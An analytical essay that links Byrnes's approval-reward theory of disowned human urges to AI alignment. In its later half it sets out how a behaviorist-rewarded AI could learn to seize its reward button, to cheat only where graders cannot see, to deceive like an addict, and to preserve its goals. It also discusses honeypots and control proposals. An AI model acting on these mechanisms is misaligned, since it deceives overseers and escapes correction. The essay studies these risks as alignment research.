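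*6 reasons* grants that urges and endorsed desires have different sources in humans, but traces the difference to innate reward signals. On Byrnes's account, endorsed desires begin with a reward for approval, and urges begin with rewards for such things as food. Both need the neocortex to turn them into plans, so it can't be what separates them. Even someone who craves candy has to remember where the shop is. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen, 2020) separately rejects the picture of a rational layer on top of a reptilian one, because brains did not evolve by adding new layers to old ones.

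The appeal to reason is partly right, because the prefrontal cortex does help people resist temptation. In a 2009 imaging study of dieters, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel found that a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex was more active when people turned down tasty but unhealthy food, and that it appeared to adjust the value another region gave to the food. The study does not show why the dieters cared about being healthy or thin, which Byrnes attributes to approval.

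Shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of how people come to value things, starts from credit assignment. A baby who gets juice acquires a small tendency to reach for juice when it is in front of her. Over a lifetime, a person accumulates many such tendencies, or shards, each active only in some situations. Some come to involve planning. For example, a shard for being a good parent can lead someone to stay home from tonight's party because they predict that their drinking shard would take over there. On this view, an ego-dystonic urge is a shard that controls behavior in a narrow set of situations, while the planning shards work against it the rest of the time.

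Shard theory deserves more attention than Byrnes gives it, because it makes a different prediction about machines. He mentions it only in passing, as one of several explanations he finds wrong, handwavy or otherwise unsatisfying. If internal conflict needs only many learned tendencies ("shards"), some of which plan, then any agent with a varied enough training history might come to fight its own urges without any social signal. Byrnes can reply that such an agent would be torn between two things it wants without regarding either as foreign, whereas people do seem to regard some of their urges as foreign. But that feeling could also come from which shards have access to speech and memory, and neither side has an experiment that separates these possibilities.

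Other theorists divide the mind into subsystems that evolved separately. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AI safety* describes this view, known as evolved modularity, in which the brain is a mixture of innate special-purpose abilities, such as one for language and one for social relations. Steven Pinker is a well-known advocate. A modular theorist can say that one module produces the desire for cake, while another manages the person's reputation and controls what the person says. Robert Trivers, and later Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, added that we evolved to deceive ourselves about our motives so that we could deceive others better. Byrnes rejects a specific instinct for self-deception as neuroscientifically implausible. He once thought that ordinary wishful thinking explained why people see admirable desires as their own, but now favors the mechanism described above.

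Pigeons are a useful check on all of these theories. In 1972, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered hungry pigeons a choice between a little grain now and twice as much after four seconds. The birds nearly always took the small helping. But when they could choose some seconds in advance, they often pecked a key that left only the large helping available later. A pigeon can therefore act against a temptation it will have later, presumably without caring what other pigeons would think. We admire people who struggle with urges partly for using methods like this, and these methods do not require Approval Reward. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the pigeons wished they liked quick grain less, so it does not contradict Byrnes's narrower claim about ownership.

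### Whose values decide which desire is authentic

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied how people decide which of someone's conflicting motives belongs to that person's "true self". *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) reports three experiments. In the first, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. The second used behavior on which American liberals and conservatives disagree, and each group tended to see the true self in behavior that fit its own values.

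The third experiment bears most directly on the idea that desires come from reason. Participants read about a man called Mark, who either believed homosexuality was wrong but felt attracted to men, or believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Which side participants saw as the real Mark depended on which side they approved of. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to choose the side that accepted homosexuality, and it made little difference whether that side was a belief or a feeling. If people identified the true self with reason, they should have chosen the belief in both versions, and if they identified it with gut feeling, they should have chosen the feeling.

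In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also believe in a good true self, and that even Americans with a low opinion of humanity do. In 2019, Brian Earp and colleagues applied the idea to addiction in experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Americans judged that someone who had become addicted to drugs was closer to being a completely different person than the same one, mainly because they thought his moral character had worsened and he had strayed from a good true self.

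This is strong evidence that observers don't judge the authenticity of another person's desires from the structure of that person's mind. An observer who thinks drug use is bad will see the craving as not really part of the addict, and will expect the addict to agree. Similarly, people's forecasts of what an AI would think of its own urges may reflect their own values.

It supports Byrnes less directly. Most of these participants were judging strangers, while his theory concerns how people sort their own desires. They also used their own values, and the experiments don't show that they got those values from people they admired. A liberal usually has liberal friends, so the two explanations predict the same answers. One could try to separate them by studying people who recently moved to a community with different values, and seeing whether their sense of which desires are their own changes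 before their moral opinions do.

### What addicts want

Addiction research explains part of what makes a craving feel foreign. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that the brain has separate systems for wanting a thing and for liking it, and that addictive drugs sensitize the wanting system. Rats with almost no dopamine will starve surrounded by food because they don't go and get it, but they lick their lips as normal rats do when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths. Mice bred to have extra dopamine run faster than normal mice toward a sweet reward but show no sign of enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use can leave a person's wanting system overreactive for years, so that the sight of a needle brings on a strong urge for a drug the person no longer enjoys much.

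That suggests a cause for the feeling of intrusion that doesn't involve other people. We can usually explain why we want things, most commonly by saying that we enjoy them. When we can no longer explain a desire this way, it may feel as if it came from outside. But this can't be the full explanation, since people also disown desires for things they still enjoy, such as candy, and a mouse with too much wanting shows no sign of objecting to it. Robinson and Berridge explain how a craving can persist after the pleasure is gone, but not why someone would then object to the craving.

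The psychologist Gene Heyman doubts that addicts are driven by anything so strong. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he argues that they choose the drug for understandable reasons. On any given day, the drug may be better than the alternatives, even though a month of heavy use is worse than a month without, so people keep using until they compare months instead of days. His main evidence is how many people stop. Lee Robins found that about a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam had been addicted to heroin or opium there, and that only about one in eight of those relapsed in the three years after coming home. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues analyzed a large American survey and found that half of the people who had become dependent on cocaine had recovered about five years after the dependence began. Reaching the same recovery rate took about 14 years for alcohol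 and about 26 for nicotine.

Heyman reports that people who quit often mention money, the law, and wanting their families' respect. Wanting respect could support Byrnes's claim, but concerns about money and the law look more like the gambler's fear for her house. Quitting therefore seems to have both social and non-social causes, which fits the cautious version of Byrnes's claim better than the strong one.

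It is hard to say how often addicts are unwilling in Frankfurt's sense. In a 2015 American survey, 68 percent of adult smokers wanted to stop. When Geoffrey Fong and colleagues asked smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States whether they would start again if they could live their lives over, about nine in ten said no. Figures for Asia vary more, from 93 percent in Thailand to 74 percent in China. But in American government surveys, more than nine in ten people with an untreated substance use disorder say they don't need treatment.

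None of these questions measures ego-dystonia well. A smoker can want to quit because cigarettes are expensive while seeing smoking as part of who he is, and a drinker who denies needing treatment may still hate his drinking. Regret varies between countries roughly as one would expect if local opinion affects it, but prices and knowledge of the health risks vary too. Regret is common, especially among smokers, but not universal, so even among humans the unwilling addict is not a good model of addiction in general.

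### People with psychopathic traits

If Approval Reward makes people take sides among their own desires, people with little of it should do so less. Byrnes suggests that at least some sociopaths have little of it. He thinks people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder fall into two groups, one with something like an anger disorder and the other, the group he has in mind, with unusually low bodily arousal. In his theory, arousal multiplies the strength of the social circuit, so low arousal would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval but leave hunger and most other drives at their normal strength.

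He uses this to explain an observation by the psychologist Martha Stout, who regards appeals for pity as a telltale sign of sociopathy. Most people dislike looking pathetic, even when it would get them something. Someone with very weak Approval Reward doesn't mind it, so he can freely use pity to get what he wants.

In May 2026, Byrnes added a second example to *Social drives 2*, saying that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a strong, anchoring sense of self. On his theory, people build their self-image largely by imagining others admiring them, so someone who gets little out of this will rarely do it and will end up with a weaker self-image. This is his most relevant point about psychopathy because it concerns the step by which approval leads people to see desires as their own. However, he offered the explanation after the fact, for some sociopaths, and other theories could also explain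 the observation.

The claim about arousal has moderate support. In 2004, Michael Lorber combined 95 studies of heart rate and skin conductance and found that psychopathic people have somewhat lower skin conductance, both at rest and during tasks, but not a lower resting heart rate. Psychiatric Times' *Neurobiology of Aggression in Antisocial Behavior, Part 1* (2026) makes a distinction like Byrnes's, between planned aggression with low arousal and reactive aggression with high arousal. But these are kinds of aggression, and one person can show both.

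Other researchers look for different causes. PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* describes the work of Dimana Atanassova of the Donders Institute, who investigates whether people with psychopathic traits have trouble noticing that a choice that used to be rewarded now brings punishment. Someone with this trouble might continue a harmful habit because he is slow to learn that it has become harmful, regardless of how he feels about approval. A review summarized in *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?* (Dolan, 2026) links psychopathy to poor sensing and regulation of the body's internal state, which is closer to Byrnes's view. There may not be a single cause. *Brainwaves reveal two different biological roots for psychopathic behavior* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which boldness was associated with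 differences in attention, and meanness with weaker emotional reactions to distressing pictures.

Readers have also raised cases that seem hard for Byrnes's theory to explain. One asked under *6 reasons* why sociopaths so often seek dominance or prestige if approval means little to them. Byrnes attributes dominance-seeking to a separate drive to be feared. Prestige is harder to explain, although a sociopath may want it for what it brings. Another reader described having almost no guilt or concern for others' distress, but a lifelong, intense sensitivity to what people think of her. This looks like a counterexample, since Byrnes derives sympathy and approval from one circuit. He suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it, because she also has difficulty perceiving her own emotions, but stressed that he was purely speculating. She thought this was part of the explanation but doubted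 it was all of it, since she does notice other strong feelings. Cases like hers can't easily refute the theory if it can explain a missing emotion as an unnoticed one.

A more direct test would be to ask addicts who score high and low on psychopathic traits whether they wish they did not want the drug, controlling for how much harm it has done them. If the high scorers wanted to quit for the sake of money and freedom but never felt the craving was foreign to them, that would give Byrnes's theory considerable support. If they disowned their cravings as often as the low scorers, approval would probably not be the main cause.

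### Why blunt people tell the truth

A disagreement about truth-seeking, disagreeable nerds shows why it matters to get the human cause right. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes tentatively favors building an AI that resembles these people, who will tell you what they think is true even if you would rather not hear it. He counts himself among them. He thinks they start with an innate dislike of being confused, which gradually shapes their self-image until they take pride in honesty. He calls this path "desire-first". In the "person-first" path, someone takes up a trait because people he admires have it. A child can come to pride herself on knowing everything about Disney princesses by either route, because she loves the films or because the cool older kids do.

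A reader objected that Byrnes bases his expectations about the AI on people like this, so it matters what drives them. Such a person could investigate or argue about endless topics, and the reader suspected that they choose one by subconsciously calculating status. The reader asked how an AI would choose if it had no desire for status or other long-term goal.

Byrnes replied that the AI should have long-term goals, but not only those, and that status explains less than the reader thinks. He doubts that genes could specify a goal as abstract as status, or make people mistaken about that motive alone. A programmer, he says, could not edit the code that trains an image classifier so that it ends up confused only about the tires of one model of car. He also points out that people sometimes stand up for a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. They act out of pride, which can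 motivate people even when they expect no future gain in status.

The lonely dissenter is a good example against the claim that people always seek status. It is a weaker answer to the reader, who could say that people choose their topics for status even if pride then keeps them honest about those topics. On that question, Byrnes relies largely on introspection. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. He attributes this mostly to pride rather than fear of other people's opinion, because he minds being caught even by someone who wouldn't care, and hardly minds annoying people when he is confident that he is right. But introspection would miss a subconscious calculation, and Byrnes has missed something similar before, when he reread his own posts for years before noticing that he was imagining an admirer.

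If the reader is right, engineers who gave an AI only the delight in understanding would leave out whatever makes such people speak up about things that matter to others. Adding a wish for approval could supply it, but Byrnes worries that an AI with that wish will learn to appear honest before it actually becomes honest. His forecast of a frank and useful AI holds only if he is right about why people like him are frank.

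## Checking addiction stories for hidden social motives

Byrnes wrote *Self-dialogue* in February 2025 to work out whether a brain-like AGI with a behaviorist reward function would scheme, that is, act cooperatively while looking for a chance to escape control. He had strong intuitions both ways, so he gave one set to an optimist and the other to a pessimist and had them argue, without knowing who would win.

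The two voices argue largely by telling stories about cookies, cigarettes and massage chairs and asking what you would do. Both know that social instincts can distort the answer, and each points out when the other forgets this.

The pessimist begins with a three-step argument. First, a reward that depends only on behavior will produce motives that concern only behavior. Second, those motives will resemble wireheading, such as a wish to seize the button that delivers the reward. Third, an AI with such a wish will scheme, because people would stop it if they knew about it.

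### How a cue earns its appeal

All the stories turn on credit assignment, which is easier to follow with a simple learning rule. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration, as Byrnes gives no formula. Suppose an agent attaches a weight to each cue it notices and predicts a reward equal to the sum of the weights of the cues present. When the reward arrives, each of those weights changes as follows:

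Change in weight = 0.1 × (reward − prediction)

Suppose a bell rings before each reward of 1. The bell's weight starts at 0, so the first reward raises it by 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. The second raises it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, to 0.19. After fifty rewards the weight is about 0.995 and has almost stopped changing, because the prediction is almost right. If a reward followed the bell only one time in five, the weight would hover around 0.2, which is low but still positive, like the pull that keeps Byrnes checking his phone for likes when there usually aren't any.

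Now suppose a lamp starts lighting up with every ring after the bell's weight has reached 1. The agent predicts a reward of 1 and receives 1, so the lamp's weight changes by 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The agent learns nothing about the lamp, even though the lamp comes before every reward. Psychologists call this blocking. If the bell and the lamp had appeared together from the start, each would have ended with a weight of 0.5.

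The cues can be thoughts as well as bells. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of someone who thinks that a pizza shop is nearby and that it would be fun to see friends, then enjoys a pizza. Credit assignment strengthens those thoughts, along with the movements of taking out a wallet and lifting a slice.

### The cookie machine and the clouds

In the pessimist's first story, a machine gives you a delicious cookie whenever something random happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. You want the cookies, but you don't come to love wispy clouds. If you could hack the machine and take the cookies with no bad consequences, you would, and you would never think about clouds again. The pessimist concludes that an AI would likewise grab the reward button and forget whatever it had been doing to earn rewards.

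The optimist traces this intuition to the cookie. You can see and hold it just before the pleasure comes, so it gets most of the credit. Under the simple rule above, your lifelong liking for cookies would block the cloud from getting any credit. But an AI's reward doesn't have to come with anything like a cookie. Developers could have a hidden program watch through a security camera and issue rewards with no visible sign beforehand.

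Both voices accept this, and the story is still useful as a warning about training. If an AI can see a person press a button before each reward, it will probably want to seize the button or force the person to press it. The pessimist drew a lesson about reward from a case in which something else came before the reward, but no social motive distorted the story.

The optimist's counter-story has no cookie. Someone has secretly put a device in your brain's reward system. He watches you through a one-way mirror and activates the device by remote control whenever you look at wispy clouds. The optimist says that you would come to like wispy clouds, and so an AI rewarded for being helpful could come to like helpfulness.

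This time the optimist has relied on a social instinct. The pessimist points out that you would come to like *looking at* wispy clouds, which is different from caring about clouds you will never see. Someone who enjoys laying his head on a soft pillow doesn't much care about soft pillows he will never touch. We do care about some things we will never see, such as whether an absent friend is happy, but on Byrnes's theory that is because our social rewards respond to thoughts. An AI with a behaviorist reward function has no such rewards. The pessimist adds that a capable AI, unlike the victim of the prank, would know where its rewards come from.

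The optimist accepts both corrections and changes the story's ending so that the man steps out from behind the mirror and tells you about the implant. You would not immediately stop wanting to look at clouds, and perhaps you never would. You also wouldn't drop everything to grab the remote control. So the optimist can still conclude that learning where a reward comes from doesn't automatically redirect the desire to its source. This is less comforting than what the optimist set out to show, because the remaining desire is for an activity of your own. In an AI it would be a desire to do the things that graders reward, and an AI could have that desire without caring how anyone's life goes.

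### The e-cigarette offer

In the pessimist's next story, you smoke and have never heard of e-cigarettes. A friend tells you that they will satisfy you in all the ways cigarettes do, and that they cost less and are healthier. If you believe her, you will want to try them. The optimist agrees but says you would still feel an urge to smoke when you saw your usual brand. If an AI keeps a similar attachment to its old ways of earning reward, that attachment might outweigh its desire for the button. The pessimist answers that a brief urge has little effect on the choices of an agent that thinks them through.

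He then makes the story stricter. You believe your friend with complete certainty, and she offers to replace your cigarettes with e-cigarettes forever, take it or leave it. You will say yes. He argues that an AI that understood the reward button would likewise take it, even though it could no longer earn people's willing approval as it had before.

Here the optimist objects that the leftover wish to smoke seems weak because the pessimist has pictured an unhappy smoker. Her craving is ego-dystonic, meaning that she doesn't want to have it, so she naturally gives it up when someone offers her a way to quit. But nothing in the story gives the AI a reason to reject its wish to be helpful.

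The pessimist tries to answer this by holding self-image equal. Suppose that you and the people you admire would think equally well of you as a smoker or a vaper, and that the only difference is something like less asthma at night. He says you would still take the deal, so what matters about the leftover urge is that it is transient, whether or not you disown it.

The pessimist bases his argument for "transient" on the difference between beliefs and desires. You may want your wallet to be full of money, but once you've seen that it's empty, you don't keep opening it expecting to find some. In a brain-like AGI, experience updates the model of the world, and desires can't directly overrule that update. (Wishful thinking works indirectly, because desires influence where you look and therefore what you learn.) Old desires have to adjust to new beliefs, and the pessimist expects any urge that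 no longer fits to fade.

When asked to explain this step by step, he describes a network of ideas, some of which have a coat of paint that makes them seem good or bad. The taste and smell of cigarettes and the feeling of smoking them all have good paint. When you hear about e-cigarettes, you add them to the network and connect them to all of these. Because you believe your friend completely, the new connections are as strong as the old ones. E-cigarettes now have the same good connections as cigarettes, plus connections to health and saving money, so they seem like the better plan.

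The optimist replies that the same argument gives the wrong answer for a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone told it that pressing a button would give it more reward than making paperclips, the pessimist's reasoning implies that it should prefer the button. But the optimist and the pessimist had always agreed that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal, since pressing the button makes no paperclips.

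The pessimist concedes and asks where he went wrong. He had left out one of the painted ideas, that this is an actual cigarette. An e-cigarette can copy the taste and smell, but it can't connect to that idea. Besides, an e-cigarette is a close copy of a cigarette, whereas pressing a reward button is nothing like helping someone.

The remaining question is how strong the missing idea is. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the sensations of smoking are worth 1 with either product, that health and savings add 0.3 to e-cigarettes, and that being an actual cigarette adds some amount *x* to cigarettes. E-cigarettes are worth more if *x* is 0.1 (1.3 to 1.1), but cigarettes are worth more if *x* is 0.5 (1.5 to 1.3). The optimist is right on this point, because the pessimist admitted that the urge has some force and then assumed, without argument, that the force was small.

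Equalizing self-image was still the correct test, and the pessimist's intuition holds up fairly well under it. Plenty of people would switch to help their asthma, with no shame involved. But this only suggests that *x* is small for cigarettes. A man who loves his pipe might refuse the same deal, and some of his *x* could be pride in being a pipe smoker. Neither case shows how large *x* would be for an AI that had learned to like finishing tasks, because that depends on how the AI learned to like them.

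### The massage chair and the brownies

The pessimist still suspects that people hold on to desires that come from social instincts but would happily trade the rest for direct reward. His example is a massage chair. If a button could produce the same good feeling in your body by stimulating your brain, with no complications about health, price or addiction, he says you would be indifferent between the chair and the button. An AI without social instincts would presumably treat everything it liked this way.

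Writing "no complications" doesn't stop the reader from imagining them. The optimist knows that the pessimist finds massage chairs slightly embarrassing, and he doubts that the pessimist can set this embarrassment aside just by deciding to. He suspects that the pessimist assumed he would be neutral without really imagining the choice.

The optimist also explains why the chair itself would have so little appeal. A massage lasts a while and produces a clear bodily feeling. That feeling gets most of the credit for the reward, and blocking leaves little for the chair. The pessimist included the feeling in his own description of the button. If he had thought that people want only reward, he could have offered reward without any sensation. He concedes this point too. The story shows that people will trade a chair for the feeling it gives them, but not that they would trade everything for reward.

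The optimist next argues that people want to eat food, not merely to experience tastes. The pessimist replies that people happily use miraculin, which makes sour things taste sweet, and that any further attachment to particular foods is probably social. But someone can enjoy a green drink and then feel disgusted on learning that it contains people, even though the taste hasn't changed. The pessimist has to admit that disgust, like the social instincts, responds to what a person is thinking. So although pride and shame are the most important human feelings to look for in a thought experiment, removing them may not be enough.

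The poisoned brownies illustrate a different mistake. The pessimist imagines a plate of brownies that look and smell like the ones you have enjoyed all your life, with a sign warning that they contain poison. You don't eat them because, he says, "You're not a moron." He concludes that a clever learner won't settle for things that merely tend to come before reward. Helpfulness usually comes before an AI's reward, but he thinks the AI will work out what really produces the reward and want that.

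The optimist thinks ordinary learning explains the brownie case. You still like brownies and feel an urge to eat one, but your expectation of a painful death is a stronger motive and overrides the urge. The pessimist then appeals to blocking, arguing that an AI that had explored everything would have one idea that predicted reward perfectly, and that every other idea would lose its appeal.

This argument is also confused. Suppose the best way for an AI to earn reward is to recharge its batteries under certain conditions, and that after thorough training it reliably does so. It might be seeking reward, or it might just want to recharge under those conditions, and its behavior would be the same either way. To tell the difference, someone would have to put it in a new situation where wireheading was possible, and the pessimist has given no argument about what it would do there. He withdraws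 the claim and admits that "not a moron" was a poor substitute for a mechanism. The phrase may also have appealed to readers' pride, since few want to side with the moron. He keeps the more modest claim that learning constantly pushes the value function toward predicting reward, so developers who want an AI to value something else have to work against that pressure.

### Breaking a rule and getting caught

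For the rest of the argument, the optimist uses a training setup designed to leave out anything like a cookie. The AI writes an email and presses "send". People pause the AI, read the email, score it, and then restart the AI with the reward going directly into its system. The AI doesn't see a button or a frowning face. Sending a good email feels satisfying to it, much as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

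A pessimist would reply that graders miss things. The same learning rule shows why this matters. Take two cues, "I broke a rule" and "someone noticed", and suppose that breaking a rule unnoticed brings a reward of +0.5, because the result looks better, while breaking it and being noticed brings −1. At first, the punishment also lowers the weight for breaking rules. If the AI breaks a rule once unnoticed and then once noticed, that weight rises to 0.05 and then falls to −0.055. After many examples of both kinds, however, the AI learns that breaking rules is good and being noticed is bad. The weights settle at +0.5 for breaking the rule and −1.5 for being noticed, the only values that get both cases right, since 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

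Perfect monitoring would have led to a different result. If someone noticed every violation, the two cues would always occur together, and each would get a value of −0.5. The AI would then expect a bad result from breaking a rule unseen, so it would never try it and discover that the reward was +0.5. The optimist hopes developers could achieve something like this by setting honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punishing a weak AI each time it took one, until it was averse to misbehaving. The pessimist doubts that graders could ever be thorough enough, because they would have to catch every bit of flattery, every slanted description and every omission, even of things barely worth mentioning.

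The pessimist had remarked that whenever he tries to imagine an AI that wants to follow norms because of a behaviorist reward, he ends up imagining one that wants to avoid getting caught. The optimist's better reply is that a human would imagine exactly this, because people follow a norm either because it has become part of who they are or because they fear getting caught. Without the first motive, a human can imagine only the second. A person who gets caught also sees somebody notice and scowl just before the punishment, whereas the AI in the email setup never sees anyone notice.

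So "noticed" may be the wrong label for the second cue. The −1.5 could belong to something like "the kind of cheating that is visible from the outside", which an AI could dislike without ever thinking about a human observer. The pessimist admits that his intuition misled him here, but the optimist still sees no way to make the AI dislike cheating itself.

The pessimist and the optimist agree on three possible attitudes that the AI might have toward human feedback. It might care explicitly, thinking about the feedback and wanting it to be good. It might care implicitly, for example by disliking visible cheating. Or it might care so little that other motives decide what it does. The pessimist began by expecting explicit concern, and the optimist expected none. They end up agreeing that no concern is implausible and that explicit concern is possible but avoidable. They consider implicit concern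 the best case, but still a very bad one, because an AI that dislikes only visible cheating has no objection to cheating that people can't see.

Byrnes wrote both voices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two researchers would be. But even without the image of a guilty person glancing over his shoulder, the conclusion needs only a few things, namely a reward that depends only on behavior, mistakes by the graders that the AI can learn to exploit, and enough training for it to do so.

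Late in the dialogue, the optimist borrows an argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A cleaner breaks a valuable vase. He could admit it, sweep up the pieces and keep quiet, make a clumsy attempt to hide what happened, or buy an identical vase and tell elaborate lies to cover the replacement. The owner likes each option less than the one before, but the last gets the best rating if it works. Honesty and successful deception therefore both get good ratings, while the behaviors between them get bad ones. If training starts an AI off honest, those low ratings might keep it honest.

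The pessimist thinks the gap seems wide because readers are judging the cleaner's motives, and people see a large difference between wanting to keep someone informed and not wanting to. A behaviorist reward gives an AI no credit for good intentions, and the actions differ mostly in small steps. A little flattery often works, and so does leaving out a borderline detail. Each small success can lead to a slightly bolder attempt.

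*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* returns to honeypots, using two comparisons to argue that an AI punished at one would learn which opportunities are traps. A prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape will still escape if a riot leaves the gates open. And if Byrnes buys a lousy scone, he learns that this scone was lousy, without concluding that good scones don't exist.

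The prisoner example is more vivid than the scone comparison, but it is weaker evidence. The prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, whereas honeypot training is supposed to shape what the AI wants in the first place. Readers may also be on his side. The example does refute the general claim that punishing attempts always removes the desire, which is mainly what Byrnes uses it for. The scone comparison has no obvious social element, and it matches the arithmetic above.

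### Refusing a drug, or a proof

Byrnes uses the term "deliberate incomplete exploration" for staying away from a drug so as not to come to want it. Someone can understand exactly how heroin acts on the brain and still not crave it. The optimist relies heavily on this idea. If an AI watched a signal that came half a second before each reward, it would soon become obsessed with the signal, so it might choose not to look.

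A cigarette is easy to avoid because the line between smoking one and not smoking one is clear. The pessimist doubts that an AI's temptations would be so easy to recognize. He imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger its reward function. While making its own films, it plays with the settings and finds that certain odd textures are even more pleasing, since they falsely trigger the part of the reward function that recognizes happy people. Each time, it aims at what it currently likes best, misses slightly, and sometimes likes the result better. It can get hooked this way without planning to. Much of its learning would also happen before it was clever enough to be careful.

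Finally, the optimist suggests that an AI with access to its own code could switch off its learning and so keep its present desires. The pessimist replies that this only helps if the desires are good at that point, and he doesn't expect them to be.

Human caution about drugs is also an unreliable guide to how careful an AI would be. People who refuse drugs often dislike the thought of being a drug user, and teenagers may try cigarettes because people they admire smoke. An AI could want to protect its current goals without feeling shame, but social motives probably make that desire stronger in humans.

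In an exchange with Byrnes, a reader brought up a mathematician who would probably refuse a drug that made him feel as if he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The reader wondered what kind of learning could make a person turn down so much reward. Byrnes answered that a proof isn't rewarding in itself. He guessed that the mathematician wants it because it would satisfy his curiosity, win him admiration, or both, and he then varied the offer:

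- A pill leads to the experience of figuring out something important and being admired for it, though not for this problem. The mathematician accepts, expecting to solve some other problem instead.
- A pill gives him a false memory of having proved the hypothesis. He refuses, since it offers neither discovery nor admiration.
- A pill gives him the same good feeling without either of those things. He refuses this as he would refuse cocaine.
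- Somebody secretly tells him the proof and lets him take the credit. Some people would accept this, and Byrnes attributes the refusals to social instincts, because admiration that you know you don't deserve can feel bad.

The original offer of a drug that "feels like a proof" mixes several of these variations, so a reader's reaction to it could come from any of them. The last variation depends most on social instincts, and an AI without them would have no reason to mind undeserved credit.

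The reader, not fully persuaded, thought that if an agent learned only from its own rewards, each increase in intelligence would move its attention from the button to the wire behind it and then to the reward signal. He believed people care about real outcomes because evolution and culture did much of their learning for them. Byrnes replied that he considers himself pretty smart and still doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs. By Byrnes's own theory, that reply could come partly from self-image. His other answer avoids this problem: an agent that values having the actual button pressed has a reason not to cut the wire, because doing so would wreck the thing it values and turn it into an agent that no longer cared.

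What a person really wants also matters for an AI that is supposed to serve them. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, starts from the proposal that AI agents should learn what humans value and promote it. He notes that we value things in several ways, through various kinds of desires and preferences and, if we learn by reinforcement, through our reward functions too. He asks which of these an AI should aim at and examines reward functions as a candidate. An AI that served the unhappy smoker's craving would hand her a cigarette, while one that served her wish about the craving would hide the pack. Her social motives are part of what such an AI has to get right, so for that purpose it would be a mistake to remove them from the example.

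### Addicts as models of deceptive machines

In a 2021 forum post, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner went further and used addiction as a real-life model of a deceptive AI. Mir-Montazeri had treated addicts on a psychiatric ward. The post opens with Dave, a composite patient who started using drugs, mostly heroin, at about 14. He repeatedly returns to his family in tears, asks to sleep on the couch for a few nights, and then disappears with whatever he can carry. Doctors learn to ignore what such patients say and watch what they do.

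The comparison rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five such means, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of them in addicts, who acquire resources, improve their techniques, and preserve their goal. The last happens mostly through drug culture, which surrounds addicts with other users, and is probably not intentional. Addicts don't try to become more intelligent, presumably because other things are easier to get.

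The addiction stories are strongest in their account of lying. Dave needs shelter and money from people who would refuse if they knew what he wanted them for, so he has an incentive to deceive them. This explanation doesn't depend on shame, pride or a wish for approval. Any agent would have the same incentive if it needed help from people who opposed its goal and could influence their beliefs, so the explanation should also apply to an AI in that position.

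Addiction treatments carry over to AI less well. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare anti-craving medicine with editing an AI's internal model of reward, and methadone with offering the AI a less harmful substitute for its goal. Neither comparison assumes that the AI wants to get better. But the same post reports that self-motivation is essential to recovery, and several treatments work by strengthening it. In motivational interviewing, patients pick cards naming their most important values, such as love or honesty, and see how drug use conflicts with them. An AI would first need to have such values, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner acknowledge that giving it those is essentially the whole alignment problem. Alcoholics Anonymous seems to work through role models and accountability to peers. Their AI version, a group of systems that monitor one another for signs of trouble, could be useful, but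 it relies on surveillance instead of a social motive.

They also give two limits of the comparison. Addicts are human, which makes them deceptively easy to imagine, so the comparison shouldn't serve as a general source of intuitions about AI. Drugs also gradually damage an addict's thinking, which limits the harm he can do. An AI has no such limit by default, so the comparison understates the danger here, whatever one thinks about shame. A commenter has since added that reward may make an AI more capable, since the training that attaches it to reward also improves its skills.

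Byrnes had discussed a plan, which he calls terrible, for making an AI crave the press of a button much as an addict craves a drug. Another commenter objected that addicts, like the smoker, often have a second-order desire to stop wanting the drug, so a clever AI might come to see its craving as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replied that this desire comes from the other drives that compete with the drug. The plan would first eliminate those drives, leaving the AI a bit like a person with severe depression, for whom music and friends have lost their appeal. The AI would then have no competing drives to make it want to remove the craving.

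This reply doesn't depend on Approval Reward, since any competing drive could be the source of the objection. That makes it a safer claim than his wider theory of why people disown their urges. But it applies only to an AI with a single dominant motive. An AI with several might well have reasons like the gambler's for wanting to be rid of a desire.

### Hunger in place of addiction

A 2026 proposal compares an AI's desire for reward to hunger instead. Training may leave an AI with desires that nobody intended, such as a desire for high scores, and some of these may be very easy to satisfy. Hunger is also easy to satisfy nowadays, and it is compatible with being a good person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Under the proposal, developers would therefore satisfy the AI's easily met desires as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

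The example of a hungry dog shows when this should help. If the trainer holds all the food and can see what the dog is doing, hunger makes the dog more obedient. If the dog is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of food, hunger makes it less helpful. Developers who ask an AI to do safety research they can't properly check are like a trainer whose dog is out of sight.

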